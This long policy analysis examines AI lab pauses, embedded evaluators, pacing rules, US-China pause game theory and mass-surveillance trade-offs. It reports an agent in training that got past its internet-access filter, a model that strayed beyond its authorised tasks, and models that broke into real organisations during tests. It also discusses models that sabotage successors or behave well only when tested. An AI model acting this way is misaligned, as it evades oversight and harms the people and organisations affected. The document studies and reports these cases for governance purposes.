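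A second pause began in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access, and that OpenAI then stopped other training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, refer to this pause in the past tense in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, but give no end date. They do not mention GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

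Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's largest pause was still in force in early December. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment, which means making an AI behave as people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Mynavi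 News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

The delay is small compared with how much faster the company now works. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take about 21 months.

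Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best evidence that the delay is real is a filing Anthropic made in October, before selling shares to the public, in which it told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in that filing could have legal consequences.

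### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter set no limits and assigned no one to check compliance. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, propose a way to make this request specific. The government would identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move staff and compute from that work to safety and to wider use of existing AI. They think invention as a whole need not slow down. As a first preparatory step, they would require companies to disclose how far they have automated their research.

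In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and he proposed three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same continuing access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, which might require exemptions from competition law. The last step would be an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

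NDTV Profit reports that evaluators would enter a company's offices, use its internal systems and read its own risk assessments. They could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality. They would see trade secrets and employees' work, so this would be targeted monitoring of sites and professionals.

Apollo Research is one of the firms that does such work, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. The Hugging Face attack came from models much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company, for instance by sabotaging its successor, long before any customer used it. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

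Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly on the results. The firm warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip company Nvidia. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

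Soon afterwards OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, so such fears would make evaluators less useful.

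Protecting trade secrets is another difficulty. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see. Even full access would not solve the scientific problem of learning from a test how a model will behave anywhere else, which Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR is very difficult.

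### A waiting period for AI that improves AI

Amodei's second essay, published with the announcement of the training delay, sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block a release or internal use that posed unacceptable risks.
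- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot do this without people but may soon be able to, and he says allowing it would be dangerous. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Evaluators would need to see which models the company's researchers were using and for what.

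The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly companies already use each AI model to build the next. Suppose a company needs six months of work with its newest model to build the next one, and can do nothing useful without it. A three-month wait would lengthen each generation by half, from six months to nine. If AI had shortened the work to one month, the same wait would quadruple the length of a generation, from one month to four. The rule therefore slows a company only moderately at the current pace but heavily during a runaway acceleration, when people would most need the time. In practice, companies could keep working with older models while they waited, so the slowdown would be smaller. They might also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would count as a much more capable model and trigger the wait.

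Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on its own models, with exemptions for safety and security work. A two-week delay would lengthen the six-month generation in the same example by about 8 per cent. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Amodei prefers thresholds for capability to a cap on compute because a company can more easily get round a limit on inputs. But thresholds require somebody to write good tests for capability and safeguards, whereas an auditor can check a compute cap by counting chips. thezvi doubts that the required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework written for a California law and another that it treats as its real policy.

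### A limit on how intelligent AI may become

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability (whether people can still follow what a model is doing). Astra's behaviour under testing suggests that this could be hard to meet.

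OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a better model has a lower score. A model that gives the actual next word an average probability of 1 in 20 (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 20. A company would find the measure hard to dispute after the fact, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures.

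Comparing companies is harder because their models may split text differently, sometimes into pieces shorter than a word. A model that gives a word a probability of 1 in 400 has a perplexity of 400 if it reads the word whole, but 20 if it reads the word as two equally predictable pieces, because 20 × 20 is 400. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

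Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Evaluators embedded at every company could provide some of that information if they all reported in the same way.

### Four options for the United States

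The most detailed plan is *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote *Plan A*. It describes four rules, starting with the simplest, that the US government could impose on American companies. The government would choose either the second or the third and work towards the fourth.

| Rule | What it limits | What auditors must see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
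| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers | Whether the chips really serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data, and people would still find cheaper ways to run models |
| Compute minimums | At least 70 per cent goes to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research | How the company divides its compute, and full records of the safety work | Most of the time gained comes before AI is very dangerous |
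| Older models only | Companies may automate AI research only with models at least nine months old | What AI models are doing inside the company | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | The estimated risk of existential catastrophe each month | Nearly everything an employee can see | Estimates are subjective, and companies or governments may press for convenient ones |

Requiring publication makes the second rule enforceable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much work does both. But a company that used the 25 per cent for capabilities would pay for the research and then have to share the results with its competitors. The project would start at about 5 per cent, let companies keep some secrets out of the published code, and raise the share if the arrangement produced useful safety work.

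The fourth rule would allow a high level of risk. The project suggests limiting each company to an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent in 17 months, the total that Gan took from the project for his model. The authors acknowledge that the threshold is enormously high, and set it there because they assume that other countries may not slow down. They estimate that the United States could stop for about a year before China caught up.

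They are confident that strong limits should begin once AI can fully automate programming. Their individual median forecasts for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits today, but all support trials of milder ones.

These rules don't require watching the public, but they could expose some people's private information. An auditor who checks whether chips are serving customers might see what the customers are asking. The project warns that carelessly designed devices attached to the network could threaten users' privacy. It suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since a company can wipe their memories afterwards. Auditors could also rely on interviews and protected whistleblowers if the penalties for cheating were harsh enough.

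### Promises without a law

Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses alone for six weeks could lose half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Companies weakened their earlier promises under this pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. In 2025 OpenAI had added a clause to its own rules that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Both companies nevertheless paused work later in 2026, so a company may pause even without a pledge to do so.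 But they chose when to stop and when to resume, and each could choose differently next time.

Amodei therefore wants the rules written into law. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but this does not show which limits they would accept. Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown and later praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

### Whom would the rules protect?

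David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger, but sincere people can still write rules that suit their company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that only firms with large legal teams could comply with Amodei's plan. He also objected that Amodei had not said how to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

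Critics got better evidence in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One critic, Nathan Calvin, said that it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One of Anthropic's chief lobbyists promised to revise the draft, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules that would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also asked that companies remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they followed the rules.

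The criticism that rules protect incumbents applies to some of these proposals more than others. Licences, audits and risk reports burden small companies more than large ones. A waiting period mostly slows whoever has the best model, while a competitor well behind the frontier would be exempt and could catch up. Rules based on compute also give officials less room to favour a company than a risk cap would, because everybody can see whether a company met a fixed percentage.

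### Research that continues in small experiments

Anthropic has continued its smaller experiments while delaying pretraining, and Amodei concedes that they will make up for part of the lost time. Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's September essay but said research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies might withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The public would then see a slowdown while the most capable models kept improving inside the companies, where the July attack began.

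Even strict limits on compute would leave room for this work. Under the AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 per cent minimums, a company with 100,000 chips could still use 5,000 of them to make its models more capable. That is enough to run 625 experiments at once on eight chips each, and developers can find many new methods at that scale. The rule would slow the company mainly when it tested the results at full scale.

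## Would rival states keep to a pause?

An American law could restrain all American companies at once, but no law binds both the United States and China. An agreement between them would have to hold even though each government would suspect the other of cheating and be tempted to cheat itself.

### Why each side would cheat

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models the problem as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. Each can keep to the pause or secretly carry on. Higher payoff numbers are better.

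| | Country B pauses | Country B advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country A pauses | 2.5 for each | 0.6 for A, 3.2 for B |
| Country A advances | 3.2 for A, 0.6 for B | 1.0 for each |

Gan supposes that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control over the other is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances, in which case it gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances alone.

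If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by advancing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would each have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring can change the result. If A discovers in time that B is cheating, A restarts its own programme and B gets only 1.0. If the chance of discovery is q, B's average payoff from cheating is q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2. This falls to 2.5, the payoff for complying, when q is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter a government even if they miss two violations out of three.

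### Gan's clock

Discovering that a state is cheating is useful only if it happens before that state overtakes its rival. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. It takes longer than six months because the follower progresses mostly by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes.

In the simplest version of his model, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + u)/δ. Here δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and u is the follower's rate of progress from this learning divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. If δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9, the catch-up time is 12 months.

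Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The later a follower starts cheating, the more research it can do each month and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the leader's head start hasn't shrunk. Inspectors then have less time to discover the violation and must look harder, which costs more. The table shows what happens if both countries pay for just enough monitoring to deter cheating.

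| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Payoff left after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country could get a payoff of 1.0 from an open race, so neither will accept less from the agreement. Each will therefore spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which is enough only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. In month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

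If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can afford to deter cheating only if the follower needs at least 13.8 months to catch up. It needs only 12 even at the start, so they never reach an agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. This version of the game no longer applies after that, because the pause in the example ends at month 36 and the leader would restart before a follower that had just begun cheating could overtake it.

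If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a violation, cooperation ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Agreement is harder when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries would not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

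### How much to trust month 18.9

Gan says the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence. He assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that governments don't renegotiate, and that overtaking the leader is decisive in itself. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits all 36 months, and the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6.

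Deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than reliably catching it in time. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a government that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. To catch 90 per cent of violations in time, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring. Even at the start, this would impose a burden of 5.2 on each country, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

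The most serious problem appears when Gan replaces the risks in his payoff table with the higher ones from his main scenario, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3 per cent. At first the leader would rather let the follower cheat than answer with a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then holds for just over four months, until month 10.4.

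The agreement also fails when the risks are lower. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 per cent risk, a race between the two carries 28 per cent. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth so little that cooperation lasts only about three days. The long agreement in the main example therefore depends on a danger great enough that governments will pay for inspections, but not so great that they would be afraid to respond to a violation.

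### Could self-interest be enough?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it as safe as possible. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad losing control of it would be.

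They describe four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that each pauses for its own sake. In Preemption, each fears its rival more than catastrophe, so both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on whether they can reassure each other. In Subversion, the leading state pauses but the trailing state uses the pause to overtake it. Preemption is most likely when the states are nearly equal, which fits Gan's finding that close rivals struggle more to reach an agreement.

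The papers differ mainly in their assumptions about how much harm a catastrophe can do. Roussel and colleagues let the harm exceed the value of winning by any amount. Gan assumes that a state always gains by cheating undetected, which follows from valuing control four times as much as survival.

If survival is worth 10 instead of 1 in Gan's table, and nothing else changes, each country gets 10.6 if both pause and 10.4 if it cheats undetected. Pausing is also better if the rival advances, so the dilemma disappears and neither country needs to inspect the other. If survival is worth 5, however, a country still gains by cheating undetected (6.4 instead of 6.1), and its rival does better by continuing to pause than by advancing in response (3.8 instead of 3.4). A moderate rise in the fear of extinction can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, although a large enough rise can make enforcement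 unnecessary.

Whether rival states would keep to a pause depends on how their governments see the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is some evidence of pressure on Washington, but little evidence about Beijing. A leader can also share the public's fear and still think that losing to a rival would be worse.

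States may also disagree about what there is to win. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the word "race" oversimplifies the two countries' aims. American private investment has favoured larger and more sophisticated models, while China leads in putting AI into physical machines and wants to make its own chips. If winning the race to superintelligence matters less than politicians think, restraint is more feasible under the moratorium model.

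### What if only the United States slowed down?

Many people expect China to continue at its present speed if the United States slows down, and eventually take the lead. A December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, disputes this. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American work.

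The estimate starts from the fact that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. They also save money by waiting for training data to become cheaper and by copying methods that already work. ChinaTalk calls all this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to reduce wind resistance.

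If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further advance takes several times as much compute as the one before. If a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) gives American companies a 13-month lead, halving their compute would shorten that lead by only about three months.

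The weakest figure in the estimate is the value of distillation, for which there is little direct evidence. Anthropic says early results suggest that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences last, Chinese companies will have less to learn from, and an American slowdown will hold them back less. They can still copy much of what a model does when it writes software, because users can see those actions. Learning from a leader also helps only a competitor that is behind. A follower that had caught up with a halted leader could continue with its own research, so the estimate supports a limited slowdown better than an open-ended American halt.

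The AI Futures Project also expects American restraint to slow China, and suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. The choice of rule could matter a great deal. In Gan's simulations, where the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on the leader's risk raises the chance that a catastrophe happens anywhere from 80 per cent to 97 per cent. Letting the leader automate research only with older models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums, which leave 5 per cent of compute for capability research, spread out the delay and lower the chance to 41 per cent.

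These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country's programme remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 86 per cent even with the compute limits. Domestic rules can therefore give countries more time to reach an agreement, but they still need one.

### What inspectors give away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspections that reveal enough to show a rival that a state is complying may also endanger that state. Gan cites their work, but he includes only resources in the cost of monitoring, not lost secrets.

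Suppose an inspector has to see at least half of a country's military sites to be confident that it isn't hiding weapons, but an enemy who had seen a third of them could plan a successful attack. No level of inspection then satisfies both governments, even if both want the agreement and inspections are free. Inspections intrude on states much as surveillance intrudes on citizens, and a government can have honest reasons for refusing them.

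Iraq had some grounds for this fear. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Such a discovery makes later inspections harder, because other governments must consider whether the inspectors are spies.

AI Frontiers suggests that AI inspections include access to staff, sites and company records. Inspectors with that access might also learn about training methods, military contracts or weaknesses that a foreign saboteur could use. Devices meant to confirm compliance without revealing much else would ease this problem, but they are unfinished.

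Gan's table shows that even a small loss of secrets might prevent an agreement. At the start of the pause, cooperation leaves each country 0.64 better off than racing. If either government would lose more than that by having its secrets exposed in inspections, it will refuse to sign. By month 18, the advantage of cooperating is only 0.04.

### Plan A as a timetable

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed proposal for an agreement of this kind. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic, an arms control deal that frees each country from worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

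| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | AI continues to advance rapidly under joint regulation |
| 2035 | Both pause frontier development at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2035 to 2040 | Researchers work on making more advanced AI safe |
| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

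Both countries would declare their compute and train models only in audited data centres, and researchers would have to work openly. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), developing verification that doesn't rely on trust would take one or two years, and inspectors would track 98.5 per cent of chips. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untracked 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, about three times the number that probably trained Astra, although a secret project would still have to collect and use them unnoticed.

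Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. Cheaper monitoring and shared safety research could extend the agreement, so the comparison doesn't show that Plan A would fail. But the plan also allows compute to grow, which shortens the time available to respond in Gan's model.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that people have underestimated the risk of the deal breaking down. The writer worries more about an open collapse than a secret project. After a collapse, both countries would have far more compute for a race than when they signed. The writer therefore wants them to prepare measures, called "mutually assured compute destruction", that would make compute easier to limit if the deal broke down.

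Neither government would have to give up economic growth in the scenario. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and an America where only 8 per cent of people have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such growth would make it easier to comply, but governments would have to maintain a delicate agreement through enormous social upheaval.

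### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything like Plan A. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

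The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he added that the governments expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had first met in September and would meet again on 27 November.

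Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which military actions the agreement covers, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. None of these announcements limits how quickly either country may develop more capable AI.

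Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for AI (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent says that the United States must stay ahead and that its own laboratories are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This is close to the belief that the winner takes everything, which makes racing most attractive in the moratorium model.

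In public, China sounds more favourable to international control. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. But human control is a broad principle, and a country could endorse it while developing AI as fast as possible.

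The incident channel is a more practical step, though it would not verify a pause. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A government could use the channel to warn about an AI agent that had escaped its controls, but would be unlikely to report its own secret training run. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

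On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Such controls could give the United States more time to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. But The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China has threatened countermeasures, and the United States could lose the cooperation it would need for inspections because of the dispute.

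## What does mass surveillance cost, and does it find the people it looks for?

Inspectors checking on a rival state know what to look for, such as a building full of chips, but police looking for a lone attacker don't know who the attacker is or whether one exists. If police have to search the whole population, almost everyone they watch will be harmless.

### One person in a million

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are would-be attackers, which is close to Bostrom's guess of one in a million. Suppose also that a government screens everybody with a system that recognises 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other people. The system finds 7,920 attackers and misses 80. It also flags about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker.

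Bayes' rule explains why such an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. The odds that a flagged person is an attacker equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. Here that ratio is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, so an alarm raises the odds from one to a million to only about one to a thousand.

Bostrom predicts that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This is a prediction about public opinion, not a recommendation. If the system caught 7,920 plotters, that ratio would allow 792,000 innocent prisoners, so the surveillance could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 10,000.

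| False alarms among innocent people | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

The table's figures are for a system that assesses each person once. Something like the freedom tag would assess them continuously. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, it would raise about 2.9 billion false alarms a year. If each took an officer one day to investigate, they would occupy about 13 million officers. Keeping false alarms down to 8 million a year would require a daily false-alarm rate of about one in 365,000.

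The 80 attackers it missed could be the larger problem. With a weapon as simple as the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, they could destroy 80 cities. To miss fewer than one attacker on average, the system would have to recognise more than 99.98 per cent of them. Its operators could lower the threshold for flagging someone, but the software would then also flag more innocent people.

### Second looks and better evidence

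A government could check every alarm a second time before acting on it. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, both checks would flag about 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 attackers. Nearly half of the people flagged twice would then be attackers.

But two checks usually make related mistakes. The software and the officer who reviews its alarm may both flag a farmer who buys fertiliser and reads about explosives. If the second check cleared only nine in ten of the innocent people the first had flagged, 800,000 would remain, or about a hundred for each attacker. Requiring two positive results would also raise the number of missed attackers from 80 to 159.

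In a note, Bostrom suggests sending the anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it needs investigation. If each citizen independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a harmless video suspicious, the video has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least ten votes. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the video's chance rises to 55 per cent. The panel would clear plainly innocent people but do much worse with ambiguous cases, which are mostly what software would send it. Reviewing 8 million alarms would also take 800 million viewings.

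Gathering better evidence helps more than judging the same evidence repeatedly. Bostrom acknowledges that prevention depends on whether officers can tell an attacker's preparations from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Very few people grow smallpox for innocent reasons, so flagging those who grow it would raise few false alarms. In his "easy nukes" scenario, everyone handles the ingredients, so handling them would not identify an attacker.

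Police can also start with a lead. If a tip narrows the search to a group in which one person in a thousand is an attacker, an alarm from the original system is right about half the time. The harm of a false alarm also depends on what the authorities do next. Bostrom mentions barring people under weak suspicion from buying dangerous equipment, or making only people on a watchlist wear the tag. Either would harm an innocent person much less than prison would.

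### What reviews of real programmes found

For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Edward Snowden, a contractor, disclosed the programme in June 2013. Analysts began with a suspicious number and looked up its contacts, then those numbers' contacts, and sometimes went a third step. If every number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would bring in 421,875 numbers.

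The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency inside the executive branch, published its review of the programme in January 2014. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped uncover an unknown plot, and it recommended ending the programme, as Free Government Information reported.

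The closest thing to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to militants in Somalia. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the board had defined usefulness too narrowly, because the records could also show quickly that a foreign plot had no American connection, and might be valuable in a future emergency. That is a reasonable defence of any precaution against rare events, but it is weaker for a programme that had run for years when investigators had the cheaper option of asking the telephone companies for a suspect's records.

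Congress adopted roughly that alternative in 2015 and left the records with the companies. Over four years, the replacement cost about $100 million and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

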